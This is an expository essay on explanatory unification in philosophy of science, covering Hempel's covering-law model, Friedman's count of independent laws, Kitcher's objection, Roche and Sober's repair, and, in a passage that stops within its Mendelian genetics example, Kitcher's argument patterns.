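# Explanatory unification as an audience-independent measure of understanding

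## The search for an objective notion of understanding, 1948 to 1974

Explanatory unification is a view in the philosophy of science about what makes something an explanation. Its defenders hold that science gives understanding by deriving many facts from few laws, or from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly. The philosopher Michael Friedman set out the view in 1974, and Philip Kitcher reworked it in the 1980s. The number of laws a body of derivations starts from and the number of facts it reaches are features of the derivations themselves. So if Friedman and Kitcher are right, it is reasonable to ask whether somebody could tell that a result is understandable without asking anybody whether they understand it.

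Understanding seems to depend on the person, since an argument that satisfies an expert may not help a beginner understand. Carl Hempel, who did more than anyone to shape the mid-century theory of explanation, kept understanding out of the theory for roughly this reason. Friedman's 1974 article starts from a disagreement with him.

### The covering-law model

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) open *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops for a moment, then rises rapidly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, and the tube expands, giving the mercury more room. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises.

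Some sentences in this account state conditions that held at the time: the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is standing in hot water. Others state general laws about how mercury and glass expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Write C₁, …, Cₖ for the conditions, L₁, …, Lᵣ for the laws and E for the sentence that describes what happened. The explanation is the deduction of E from all the Cs and Ls together. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological (D-N) model, where "nomological" means having to do with laws. The broader term "covering-law model" also includes the statistical versions Hempel developed later.

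Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a correct explanation. The statement to be explained must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws that the deduction needs. They must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly support the premises, but rejected this because an explanation could then be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next, when new evidence counted against it. They preferred to say that such an explanation had never been correct, even if it had once been reasonable to accept it. Whether an explanation is correct therefore depends only on logic and the facts, regardless of what anyone believes at the time.

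The article drew little notice for ten years, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon recounts in *The First Decade (1948-57)*. After that it became the received view, and other philosophers argued against it.

### Why Hempel left understanding out

Seventeen years later, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel granted that explaining something to a person means making that person understand it. An account that explains a fact to one person in this everyday sense may be unintelligible or irrelevant to another, or the other person may see nothing that needs explaining. Hempel calls such notions pragmatic, because applying them requires referring to the people involved. He says that words such as "comprehensible" do not belong to the vocabulary of logic.

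In one of his examples, taken from a newspaper, a man noticed that his house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood directly under the thermostat, so it warmed the thermostat and shut the heating off. The man was satisfied once someone told him this, though nobody had mentioned a law. Satisfying a questioner is plainly different from meeting the demands of the D-N model, and Hempel thought the difference harmless as long as nobody confused the two.

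Hempel models the distinction on mathematical proof. An argument may convince a novice without being a proof to a mathematician, and the novice may get nothing from a proof that the mathematician finds illuminating. Psychologists can study such differences, as Jean Piaget did with the standards of proof that children hold at different ages. Mathematics itself needs a concept of proof under which an argument either proves a given sentence or does not, regardless of who reads it. Logicians can define such a concept for a branch of mathematics once they have put that branch into a formal language. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that was likewise independent of its audience.

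### Friedman's reply

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, shares Hempel's aim of finding a notion of explanation that does not vary from person to person. But he argues that Hempel's case for leaving understanding out depends on conflating two senses of "pragmatic". A notion is pragmatic in the psychological sense when it concerns people's thoughts, beliefs and attitudes, and in the subjective sense when it varies from person to person. Understanding is certainly psychological, but it does not follow that it is subjective.

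Friedman compares understanding to rational belief. Belief is plainly psychological, but if it is rational to believe a sentence on certain evidence, it is rational for anyone to believe it on that evidence. He sees no reason why understanding should not be objective in the same way.

The charge seems fair to Hempel. His passage on proof asks, in one sentence, for a concept that does not vary with individuals and that makes no mention of persons, as if these were a single demand. Rational belief shows that they are two. Still, the parallel with rational belief suggests only that an objective sense of scientific understanding is possible. Friedman says he does not see why there can't be one, but to show that there is one he would have to produce it. Rational belief is also always relative to evidence. An objective notion of understanding modeled on it would be relative to something too, and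 it would then matter who supplies that something.

Friedman also changes what needs explaining. He opens by asking why water turns to steam when heated, which is a question about a general regularity rather than a single event. He thinks explanations of regularities are far more typical of physics. Hempel and Oppenheim had mentioned this type of explanation. For instance, one can deduce Galileo's law of free fall from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. But Salmon points out in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that neither the 1948 article nor Hempel's later essay attempts an account of how laws explain laws.

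### Three accounts of understanding that Friedman rejects

Hempel did, despite himself, link explanation to understanding. He writes that a D-N argument shows that the event "was to be expected", and in that sense lets us understand why it occurred. Friedman answers that we can expect an event without understanding why it occurs. A falling barometer gives excellent grounds for expecting a storm, as Koplik spots do for measles, but neither explains why the storm or the measles came. The proposal works even less well for laws. A law does not occur at a particular time, so nobody can expect it beforehand, and "it was to be expected" can only mean "there are grounds for believing it". Someone can have overwhelming grounds for believing that water boils without having any idea why it does.

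We can also understand an event that we had no grounds to expect. Salmon reports the philosopher Peter Railton's observation that the radioactive decay of a given atom may be very improbable, even though physicists know the statistical laws that govern it. Nobody was entitled to expect the decay at that moment, but it fits the laws. Hempel himself says at the end of the same essay that understanding consists in seeing that the phenomenon fits into a system of laws, and he no longer mentions expectation. Salmon suspects that Hempel never noticed the change.

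A second and more popular account holds that to explain is to reduce the unfamiliar to the familiar. The physicist Percy Bridgman thought that an explanation reduces a situation to elements we take for granted, "so our curiosity rests". On this account, we can understand gases because we can picture their molecules as tiny billiard balls. Friedman objects that everyone is familiar with refrigerators and televisions, but hardly anyone understands why they behave as they do. Physics also regularly explains familiar things, like the bending of light, in terms of much stranger ones, like electromagnetic waves. If explanations had to appeal to the familiar, most of modern physics could not explain anything.

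Hempel and Oppenheim had already objected in 1948 that familiarity cannot serve as a standard, because how familiar an idea seems varies from person to person and from time to time. In 1965 Hempel added the example of the dark night sky, which is as familiar as anything could be. Yet in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers derived from a few plausible assumptions that the whole sky should be uniformly bright. Hempel's explanation is that the universe is expanding, so the light of distant stars loses much of its energy, and few people would call that idea familiar. A feeling of familiarity can also arise where there is no explanation at all. As Hempel remarks, "Familiarity breeds content, but no insight." Some writers on telepathy proposed that human minds are like islands joined under the sea by a common subconscious. The picture is easy to grasp, but one cannot derive from it when telepathy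 should occur, or whether it should.

The philosopher Michael Scriven rejected the familiarity account of explanation but proposed something close to it, that an explanation connects the puzzling thing to what the questioner already understands. Friedman replies that physicists explain a great deal by the behaviour of fundamental particles without understanding why the particles behave that way. That behaviour is a brute fact, but this does not make it worse at explaining other facts.

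Friedman calls the third account the "intellectual fashion" view, a label he admits is rather uncharitable. Stephen Toulmin argued that the scientists of each period treat certain kinds of behaviour as natural and in need of no explanation. They explain everything else by relating it to these "ideals of natural order", and what counts as understanding changes when the ideals do. N. R. Hanson described how a theory might gain this status. Scientists first treat it as a black box that merely yields predictions. With success it becomes a grey box. Once it has connected previously separate areas of research, it becomes a glass box, and people start to judge intelligibility by its standard.

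Friedman offers no counterexample to the fashion view, and he concedes that it has a lot of historical support, since what looked like an explanation to one scientist often looked like a calculating device to another. He objects that it would be desirable to have a sense of understanding on which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided it, and that only prejudice makes some phenomena seem more self-explanatory than others. But he allows that the fashion view "may ultimately be the best that we can do". This is the weakest of his rejections, because it gives a reason to look for a better account but defeats the fashion view only if one is found.

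### The three requirements

Friedman draws three requirements for a theory of explanation from these failures. It should be general, counting as explanatory most of the theories we all regard as explanatory. It should be objective, so that what counts as an explanation does not depend on the tastes of a scientist or a period. And it should connect explanation with understanding, so that we know what kind of understanding explanations provide and how they provide it. The familiarity view fails on generality and the fashion view on objectivity. The D-N model does well on objectivity, but Friedman finds that its defenders have never said why deduction from laws makes the world more intelligible.

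Friedman's generality requirement relies on human judgements about which theories "we all regard as explanatory". He uses these judgements to test his theory of explanation, much as someone might check a new thermometer against water that everybody agrees is boiling. They are not inputs to the measurement itself, but a measure of understanding that satisfied no one's sense of what explains would still fail by his own standard.

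### How independent of the audience?

Friedman also asks only for a sense of understanding on which what is comprehensible stays constant "for a relatively large class of people", not for everyone. He does not say how large the class must be. It cannot be as small as the physicists of one period, because then Toulmin's ideals would qualify and the objectivity requirement would be pointless. It presumably has to stretch across periods. He leaves open whether it has to include people with no scientific training.

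A measure of understanding can be independent of its audience in at least three ways, and they are worth keeping apart.

The weakest demand on an objective notion of understanding is that its verdict be the same for everyone. A definition can meet this demand and still refer to readers, as long as the choice of reader makes no difference. Hu (2021) gives a clear example in *Hempel on scientific understanding*. Hempel appears to hold that understanding depends on a person's beliefs and abilities, that the quality of an explanation does not, and that a good explanation is one that provides understanding. These claims look inconsistent. Some commentators conclude that Hempel contradicted himself, while others, including Henk de Regt, deny that he held the last claim. Hu instead imagines ideal scientists who are initially puzzled, but who can tell whether each premise is true, see what follows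 from the premises, and apply the laws to new cases. An explanation that gave one of them understanding would give it to all of them, so its quality is objective even though understanding remains a state of mind. Hu admits that Hempel never argued this way. The proposal removes the inconsistency, but it makes the definition depend on a reader whose abilities somebody has to specify.

A stronger demand is that the definition not mention a reader at all, which is what "audience-independent" means without qualification. Hempel's concept of proof and the D-N model both meet this demand, because we apply them by inspecting the argument and, for the D-N model, checking its premises against the world. This is the demand that matters most for machine-generated results, since a computer can certify a derivation as correct when no person can see why its conclusion holds, and then there may be no competent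 reader to ask.

Even the D-N model has some trouble meeting the strongest demand, that people supply none of the inputs, because it needs laws. Salmon compares the sentence that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms with the same sentence about enriched uranium. Assuming both are true, the uranium sentence is a law, since a lump of enriched uranium explodes long before it gets that big. The gold sentence is an accident, true only because nobody has ever put that much gold in one ball. Yet the two have the same logical form, and Hempel and Oppenheim's criteria for laws do not separate them. Salmon leaves unresolved whether the difference is in the world or only in our psychology and purposes. R. B. Braithwaite argued in 1953 that it lies in the different roles the sentences play in our thinking. If he was right, people supply part of what the D-N model needs, even though its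 definition doesn't mention them.

Friedman's own proposal is open to the same question. He holds that an explanation gives understanding by reducing the number of independent laws we have to accept, and his definition mentions no reader. But he counts those laws relative to K, the set of statements that the scientific community accepts at a given time, so the count can depend on what that community believes.

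## Friedman's count of independent laws, 1974, and its critics

Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, on which a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From those laws physicists can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Friedman thinks that if the theory did only this, it would add nothing to our understanding, because we would have replaced one brute fact, that gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, with another, that molecules obey mechanics. But physicists can also derive Graham's law, which gives the rates at which different gases diffuse, and (within limits) the specific heats of gases, the amounts of heat needed to warm them, so one brute fact replaces three. The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies, which extends the reduction well beyond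 gases.

Friedman claims that this kind of reduction is the essence of scientific explanation. Hempel had noticed that good theories unify the laws they explain, but Friedman knows of only one earlier writer who treated this as the essence of explanation, William Kneale, in a 1949 book.

It is not obvious that deriving the gas laws from mechanics reduces the number of independent laws. *Explanation = unification?* (Roche and Sober, 2017) points out that such derivations may need bridge laws, which connect the vocabulary of mechanics with the vocabulary of gases. One standard bridge law links the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its moving molecules. If the derivations of two gas laws need two different bridge laws, and these are independent of each other and of mechanics, then three laws replace two, counting mechanics as one law. The gas laws presumably share most of their bridge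 laws, so the total probably still falls in Friedman's example, but confirming this requires counting the laws.

### What counts as one law

Friedman represents each phenomenon by a law-like sentence, which states a general regularity. K, the set of accepted statements, therefore contains only law-like sentences, and he takes it to include all their law-like consequences. This makes K infinite, as Roche and Sober note, so a new law could not make K smaller, but it could reduce the number of independent laws in K.

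The laws of mechanics, taken together as a single law, entail the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws (which Friedman counts as one), so we can replace four laws with one. But we can get the same reduction without any physics by joining the four laws with "and". The result is one sentence that entails all four, but it doesn't help anyone understand gases or planets better.

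Logical form alone does not settle how many laws a theory contains. If C is really four laws because it is logically equivalent to a set of four, then M is several laws too. Let B be the Boyle-Charles law, or any other consequence of M. M entails both B and "if B, then M", and the two together entail M, so M is logically equivalent to the pair. Using other consequences in the same way turns M into three sentences, or four, or as many as we like.

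The covering-law model had already faced the same problem. A conjunction of two laws entails each of them but doesn't normally explain either, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a footnote that they could not say how to exclude such cases. If Friedman could find a principled way to count laws, he would also solve their problem.

### Independent acceptability

Friedman's solution is to look at the grounds for accepting each sentence. Galileo's law and Graham's law each have their own evidence. But perhaps the only grounds for accepting "if gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, then everything obeys mechanics" are that it follows from mechanics.

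He therefore says that one sentence is acceptable independently of another when there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the second. He admits that he has nothing very illuminating to add about this notion, but he does state two conditions that it satisfies:

1. If S entails Q, then S is not acceptable independently of Q. Grounds that are good enough for S are good enough for anything that follows from S.
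2. If S is acceptable independently of P, and Q entails P, then S is acceptable independently of Q. Grounds that fall short of P also fall short of anything stronger than P.

The relation can hold in only one direction. Galileo's law is acceptable independently of M, because timing falling bodies does not establish the whole of mechanics, but M is not acceptable independently of Galileo's law, because M entails it.

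The rest of the machinery follows in five definitions:

- A *partition* of a sentence S is a set of sentences that is logically equivalent to S, where each member is acceptable independently of S.
- A sentence is *K-atomic* if it has no partition. Roughly, it is one law and not several.
- A *K-partition* of a set of sentences is a set of K-atomic sentences logically equivalent to it. Friedman assumes that every set has one.
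- The *K-cardinality* of a set Δ, written K-card(Δ), is the size of its smallest K-partition.
- S *reduces* Δ if K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ), that is, if adding S to the set lowers the count.

Adding a sentence to a set can lower its K-cardinality, because this counts the separate assumptions we need to derive the whole set, and a strong new law may make many of the old assumptions unnecessary.

### Working the count

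Suppose that each of the four laws is K-atomic. The set containing them has a K-cardinality of 4. (Friedman says that the K-cardinality of their conjunction is "at least 4". He does not prove that no smaller set of K-atomic sentences is logically equivalent to the four laws, but this is natural to assume.) Now add C, the conjunction. The enlarged set is logically equivalent to the old one, so its smallest K-partition is still the four laws and its K-cardinality is still 4. C therefore does not reduce the set. C cannot count as a single law either, since its four conjuncts are a partition of it.

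If we add M instead, the enlarged set is logically equivalent to M alone, because M entails the four laws. Assuming for now that M is K-atomic, the set's smallest K-partition is {M}, and its K-cardinality drops from 4 to 1.

To turn this into a definition of explanation, Friedman has to say which set a law must reduce. He chooses the set of the law's own independently acceptable consequences, which he writes conK(S). His first definition is:

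(D1) S₁ explains S₂ if and only if S₂ belongs to conK(S₁) and S₁ reduces conK(S₁).

This fits his remarks about gases. If the Boyle-Charles law were the only independently acceptable consequence of M, the count would be 1 with or without M, so M would not reduce anything and would not explain the law. M needs a second independently acceptable consequence to reduce the count. The definition also deals with the old problem about conjunctions, since C does not reduce the set of its own consequences and so does not explain its conjuncts.

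Friedman immediately finds (D1) too strong. Suppose M explains the Boyle-Charles law, and join M to some unrelated law N that has evidence of its own. The conjunction of M and N has a partition, namely {M, N}, and it does not reduce the set of its own consequences. Adding an irrelevant law has destroyed a good explanation. So he weakens the definition:

(D1′) S₁ explains S₂ if and only if some partition of S₁ has a member Sᵢ such that S₂ belongs to conK(Sᵢ) and Sᵢ reduces conK(Sᵢ).

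Under (D1′), a conjunction explains whatever one of its parts explains. Roche and Sober doubt that this improves on (D1), and they work with (D1) instead. They find it implausible that a law together with something wholly irrelevant should count as an explanation. As worded, (D1′) also prevents a K-atomic law from explaining anything by itself, because such a law has no partition. We can fix this by letting a K-atomic law count as its own sole part, which is surely what Friedman meant.

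### Why understanding is global

Friedman says that scientific understanding is global rather than local. It belongs to our whole picture of nature, which gets simpler when the number of independent laws falls. So no single derivation makes its conclusion intelligible by itself. The derivation of the Boyle-Charles law takes the same steps whether or not anyone can also derive Graham's law from mechanics, but it contributes to understanding only if they can.

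Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, contrasts Friedman's account with the older views of Hempel and Scriven. Hempel could explain why a particular penny conducts electricity by saying that it is copper and that copper conducts. Scriven could explain a stain on a carpet by saying that a clumsy professor knocked over a bottle of ink. Neither explanation requires looking at the rest of science, but Friedman's account does, because on his view an explanation must reduce the number of assumptions that our whole body of knowledge needs.

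Friedman thinks earlier philosophers went wrong because they looked only at the explaining law, the explained law and the relation between them. If understanding has to come from those three things, the explaining law seems to need some special quality, perhaps being familiar or natural. On Friedman's global view, the explaining law can be as strange as quantum mechanics, as long as accepting it lets us accept fewer independent laws overall.

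Friedman uses the same idea to answer an old argument that science never really explains anything, because it only replaces one puzzling phenomenon with another that is just as puzzling. The usual reply, which Friedman himself used against Scriven, is that an unexplained law can still explain other things. He thinks this is true but inadequate, because a critic can still ask how replacing one puzzle with another increases our total understanding. He answers that science replaces several puzzles with one.

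Roche and Sober are not convinced that explanation requires unification. If a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, the right explanation is that their colours have separate causes and the match is a coincidence, which does not unify the two facts. They say the same goes for the generalisations that all roses are red and that all fire hydrants are red. They also suspect that unification appeals to us partly because unified theories are often better supported by the evidence, which is a reason to believe a theory rather than an account of what it explains. They allow that unification might still be the key to how one law of nature explains another, the only kind of explanation that Friedman's definitions cover.

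### Kitcher's objection

Two years after Friedman's article, Kitcher (1976), in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification*, raised an objection that most philosophers took to be fatal. Roche and Sober give the reasoning behind it, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S is not K-atomic. Then S has a partition, say {S₁, S₂}.
2. S entails S₁ and S₂, and each is acceptable independently of S. So both belong to conK(S).
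3. S₁ and S₂ together entail S. So conK(S) as a whole entails S.
4. S entails everything in conK(S). So conK(S) is logically equivalent to conK(S) together with S.
5. Logically equivalent sets have the same K-partitions, and therefore the same K-cardinality.
6. So S does not reduce conK(S), and by (D1) S explains nothing.

So only K-atomic laws can explain. Roche and Sober show that (D1) amounts to a simpler test: a law explains one of its independently acceptable consequences if and only if the law is K-atomic and has at least two consequences that are acceptable independently of it and of each other.

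This is a problem because scientists often need several laws together. Kitcher's example is the law of adiabatic expansion, which describes a gas that expands without gaining or losing heat. It says that PV^γ stays constant, where P is pressure, V is volume and γ is a constant for the gas. The derivation uses both the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics. For one mole of gas, the first law says that the energy lost in cooling equals the work done in expanding:

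C dT = −P dV

Here C is the gas's heat capacity at constant volume and T is its temperature. The Boyle-Charles law says that PV = RT, where R is a constant, so R dT = P dV + V dP. Eliminating dT gives

(C + R) P dV + C V dP = 0

and integrating this gives PV^γ = constant, with γ = (C + R)/C. Neither law would be enough alone, since the first says nothing about how pressure depends on temperature and the second says nothing about heat or work. But each has its own evidence, so their conjunction is not K-atomic. By (D1), it does not explain adiabatic expansion. (Strictly, the derivation also assumes that the heat capacity is constant. If that is a third law, then Kitcher's example is even worse for Friedman.)

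Each step of Kitcher's argument seems to hold. Step 2 uses only the definitions of a partition and of conK(S), and step 5 follows because Friedman defines K-partitions by logical equivalence. Roche and Sober, who defend Friedman's general idea against Kitcher, agree that the objection refutes the definition.

It also refutes Friedman's own example. We assumed in the worked count above that M was K-atomic, but Friedman introduces it as the conjunction of the laws of mechanics. Suppose there are three of these laws, each K-atomic and each with some evidence of its own. M does reduce the set containing the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws, because the count falls from 4 to 3. But (D1) requires M to reduce conK(M), which also contains the three laws of mechanics, since they too are independently acceptable consequences of M. The K-cardinality of conK(M) is 3 both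 before and after we add M, so M explains none of the four laws. Friedman's informal idea gives the right answer here, but the definition fails because conK(M) already contains M's own parts.

(D1′) helps with only some of these cases. It allows a conjunction to explain something if one of its parts could do so alone, so M and an irrelevant law N can together explain the Boyle-Charles law, provided that M is K-atomic. It does not help when the explanation needs more than one part. By Kitcher's argument, the explanatory part Sᵢ must itself be K-atomic and must entail the result without the other parts, but neither the Boyle-Charles law nor the first law of thermodynamics alone entails the law of adiabatic expansion. There might be another way to divide the conjunction so that a single K-atomic part entails the law, but there is no reason to expect that such a part exists. If it did, we would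 have to say that this contrived part explains adiabatic expansion, rather than the two laws that physicists actually use.

### Roche and Sober's repair

Roche and Sober think Friedman's idea can survive if we are stricter about what counts as a consequence. They say that X relevantly entails Y when X entails Y in the ordinary sense and every part of X is needed for the entailment. That is, for every occurrence of a non-logical term in X, some replacement for it would break the entailment.

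For example, "if F then G, and F" relevantly entails G, because G no longer follows if we replace any one letter in the premises with an unrelated one. "F and G" entails F but does not relevantly entail it, because F still follows if we replace G with anything else. So no conjunction relevantly entails its own conjuncts.

They then rewrite the definition. X explains Y if and only if X relevantly entails Y, Y is acceptable independently of X, and X reduces the set of independently acceptable sentences that it relevantly entails. A conjunction's own parts no longer belong to the comparison set, which blocks step 2 of Kitcher's argument. Suppose two laws jointly and relevantly entail three independent results, which have a K-cardinality of 3. Adding the conjunction of the two laws reduces this to 2, so the laws together explain all three results. The Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics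 could explain adiabatic expansion in the same way, if at least two other independent results also depend on both of them.

Under the definition's last condition, two laws that jointly entail a single result do not explain it, however good the derivation looks. A defender of unification may be happy with this, since deriving one law from two others does not reduce the number of laws.

The repair also causes trouble for Friedman's starting example. His laws of mechanics must include the law of gravitation to yield Kepler's laws. But the usual derivation of the Boyle-Charles law doesn't use gravitation, so the full conjunction of the laws of mechanics does not relevantly entail the Boyle-Charles law, and does not explain it. The laws of motion might still explain it without gravitation, but only by reducing a smaller set of results that excludes Kepler's laws. The repaired definition splits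 mechanics into bundles of laws to be checked separately, while Friedman's point was that one theory covers both gases and planets. Roche and Sober say that their definition may have a technical flaw and that they see no reason why someone couldn't fix it. They may be right, but this flaw seems to affect the main idea and not just the details.

### Dependence on the evidence

Roche and Sober themselves object to the notion of independent acceptability, which Kitcher did not analyse. Whether one sentence is acceptable independently of another depends on what grounds there are for accepting them, and Roche and Sober take "grounds" to mean evidence. On their reading, evidence is sufficient for accepting a sentence when it makes the sentence's probability higher than some threshold c, where c is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

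They then compare two situations in which the accepted laws are L₁, L₂ and L₃, along with their consequences. All three laws are K-atomic, and L₃ entails the other two. In Situation 1 there is separate evidence for each law, and neither the evidence for L₁ nor the evidence for L₂ is strong enough on its own to support L₃. So L₁ and L₂ are independently acceptable consequences of L₃, the count falls from 2 to 1, and L₃ explains them both. In Situation 2 all the evidence is for L₃, and it supports L₁ and L₂ only because they follow from L₃. So L₃ has no independently acceptable consequences and explains nothing.

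If physicists derive a new regularity from a well-supported theory before anyone has tested the regularity directly, then on Friedman's account the theory does not yet explain it. The theory may start to explain it once somebody does the experiment, even though the laws and the entailments are the same before and after.

An example of Salmon's shows that evidence can also take explanatory power away. He divides Newton's law of gravitation into three parts, according to the sizes of the bodies involved:

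- When both bodies are of astronomical size, the evidence comes from the motions of the planets and the moon.
- When one body is astronomical and the other is smaller, the evidence comes from Newton's apple and everything else that falls.
- When both are smaller, the evidence comes from Henry Cavendish's laboratory experiment with a torsion balance.

Each part has its own evidence, so Newton's law is not K-atomic and, by Kitcher's argument, explains nothing. But before anyone had measured the attraction between two small bodies, the only reason to accept the third part was that it followed from the general law, so this division would not have been a partition. As far as this division goes, (D1) implies that Newton's law could explain Kepler's laws only until Cavendish confirmed it in the laboratory. (D1′) only moves the problem, because the explanation now has to come from the part about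 astronomical bodies. That part divides again, into the attraction between the sun and the planets and the attraction between the planets and their moons. Salmon thinks we can divide almost any universal statement this way.

Salmon put a worry of this kind to Friedman in correspondence, and Roche and Sober quote Friedman's answer. We can divide "all F are G" into a statement about the Fs that are H and another about the Fs that are not H. Friedman answered that our only grounds for accepting the two halves are usually that they follow from the general statement. If we had tested both halves directly, he said, the general statement would be "just a summary of what we already know" and would not explain them. That may be right for a list of separately checked cases, but it is hard to think of Newton's law as a mere summary of work on planets, apples and torsion balances. The answer also conflicts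 with Friedman's own definition, as Roche and Sober point out. If we have no independent grounds for the two halves, they are not in the set of independently acceptable consequences, so the general statement doesn't explain them in that case either.

Friedman's definition thus makes two demands that are in tension. A law can explain its consequences only if some of them have evidence of their own. But once those with their own evidence are jointly equivalent to the law, the law is no longer K-atomic and explains nothing. This is most likely to happen to the best-tested laws.

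Roche and Sober give two arguments that explanation should not depend on evidence at all. First, when one event causes another, it explains the other whether or not anyone has evidence of this, and there were causal facts long before there were scientists. They take this as some reason to think that explanations of laws work the same way. Second, an uncontroversial explanation of one law by another usually includes a derivation, which need not cite the evidence for its premises or its conclusion. Friedman refers to the scientific community and not to individual scientists, but this doesn't solve the problem. Explanation should not depend on how a community got its evidence either, and some members of a community may be in Situation 1 while others are in Situation 2.

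Friedman could reply that rational belief, his model for an objective notion of understanding, also depends on evidence. He also described unification as a reduction in what we have to accept, which might reasonably differ between communities that have observed different things. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because he denies that we can tell whether a derivation explains from that derivation alone. But this reply is more convincing for understanding than for explanation, since it seems wrong that Newton's law should stop explaining the orbits because an experiment confirmed it.

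Because Friedman's measure depends on evidence, a computer could not calculate it just by checking which laws entail which others. To find the K-cardinality of a set, it would also need a list of the accepted laws, a record of which evidence supports which laws, and a value for c. People supply all of these inputs, and Roche and Sober note that if the choice of c is subjective, Friedman's theory is subjective too. The measure is still audience-independent, because none of the inputs is a reader's report of what he or she understands.

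### Removing the evidence

Roche and Sober consider a definition that does not refer to the community. On this definition, S is acceptable independently of Q if there could be evidence, whether or not anybody has it, that made S acceptable without making Q acceptable. More exactly, there must be some possible evidence E and some probability function p such that p(S | E) > c and p(Q | E) ≤ c. Situations 1 and 2 then get the same verdict, because the evidence that people have in one is possible evidence in the other.

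But on this definition, nearly everything is independently acceptable. Roche and Sober prove that S fails to be acceptable independently of Q only when S entails Q. "All F are G", for example, divides into a claim about the Fs that are H and a claim about the Fs that are not H. Neither claim entails the whole, so each is acceptable independently of it, and "all F are G" is not K-atomic. They show that every other law-like sentence divides in a similar way. The definition therefore implies that there are no K-atomic laws and that nothing explains anything. It reduces independent acceptability to logical independence, which Friedman had already rejected as a way of counting laws.

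They also try requiring that the evidence raise the probability of S as well as make it high. This is worse, because two sentences then fail to be independently acceptable only when they are logically equivalent. Laws still divide without limit, and both of Friedman's conditions on independent acceptability become false.

Roche and Sober do not claim to have ruled out every possible definition, and they mention that other theories of evidence may offer something better. But in the versions they examine, the actual evidence stopped laws from dividing endlessly, so without some replacement for it there is nothing to count.

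According to Roche and Sober, Friedman still thought the basic idea was right even after Kitcher's criticism. Kitcher also accepted that explanation is unification, as Salmon notes, but he counted patterns of argument instead of laws.

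## Kitcher's argument patterns, 1981 to 1989

In *Explanatory Unification*, Kitcher (1981) set out to develop a view that he thought the logical empiricists, the school Hempel belonged to, had sometimes suggested but never officially adopted. One of his examples was Newton's *Principia*, in which Newton used one kind of mechanical reasoning to derive the behaviour of many different things. Newton hoped that the rest of nature could be derived in the same way, and his successors looked for new forces with laws like the law of gravitation. Each new force would have added a law to physics, but physicists would have reasoned from all of these laws in the same way.

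Kitcher gave the fullest version of his account eight years later, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. Friedman's reasoning suggests looking for the best trade-off between few premises and many conclusions. Kitcher thinks this is nearly right, but he counts patterns of derivation instead of premises. On his view, we understand more when we can derive descriptions of many phenomena by using the same few patterns repeatedly.

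This change removes Friedman's difficulty with adiabatic expansion. A pattern can have any number of premises, so it doesn't matter how many laws a derivation uses, as long as its pattern is also useful elsewhere. We also don't have to decide whether each law has evidence of its own.

### Why the steps matter

Hempel treated an argument as a set of premises paired with a conclusion. Kitcher treated it as a derivation, a sequence of statements in which each is either marked as a premise or said to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule.

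Kitcher needs the steps because they are what derivations have in common. The derivations of two planets' paths have different premises and conclusions, but a physicist goes through the same steps in both.

Kitcher also takes up the historian Thomas Kuhn's observation that many students can state Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations but can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter. If a theory were only a set of statements, these students would know it. Kitcher's explanation is that they haven't absorbed the theory's patterns of argument, which he counts as part of the theory.

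### The parts of a pattern

A *schematic sentence* is a sentence in which dummy letters have replaced some of the non-logical words. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" can become "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". (An allele is one version of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for an allele when it has two copies of it.) The *filling instructions* specify what may replace each letter, in this case the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P.

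A *schematic argument* is a sequence of schematic sentences. Its *classification* specifies which lines are premises, which lines follow from which others, and which rules of inference are used. An *argument pattern* consists of a schematic argument, its classification, and filling instructions for each line.

A derivation is an instance of a pattern if it has the same number of lines as the pattern's schematic argument, each line comes from filling in the corresponding schematic sentence according to the filling instructions, and each line has the role that the classification gives it. A pattern can therefore fix the vocabulary of its instances as well as their logical form. Logicians usually fix only the form, so they can treat a derivation about peas and one about planets as the same.

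### One pattern, two crosses

Kitcher's simplest pattern from genetics, which he calls Mendel, is for answering questions about the traits to expect among the offspring of a cross. The table shows a slightly shortened version with two instances.

| Line | Pattern | Peas | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are two alleles, A and a. A is dominant and a is recessive. | The alleles are R and r. R is dominant. | The alleles are C and c. C is dominant. |
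| 2 | AA and Aa individuals have trait P. aa individuals have trait P′. | RR and Rr plants have red flowers. rr plants have white flowers. | CC and Cc mice have coloured coats. cc mice are albino. |
| 3 | The individuals i₁, i₂, … have the allele pairs G₁, G₂, … | Both parents are Rr. | The mother is Cc and the father is cc. |
| 4 | An individual passes each of its two alleles to any given offspring with probability ½. | The same | The same |
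| 5 | The expected distribution of allele pairs among the offspring is D. | ¼ RR, ½ Rr, ¼ rr | ½ Cc, ½ cc |
| 6 | The expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E. | ¾ red, ¼ white | ½ coloured, ½ albino |

According to the classification, the first four lines are premises. Line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 by the principles of probability, and line 6 follows from lines 2 and 5. Line 3 also comes with a check that the allele pairs fit the individuals' actual traits. For example, both pea parents must have red flowers because, by line 2, Rr plants have red flowers.

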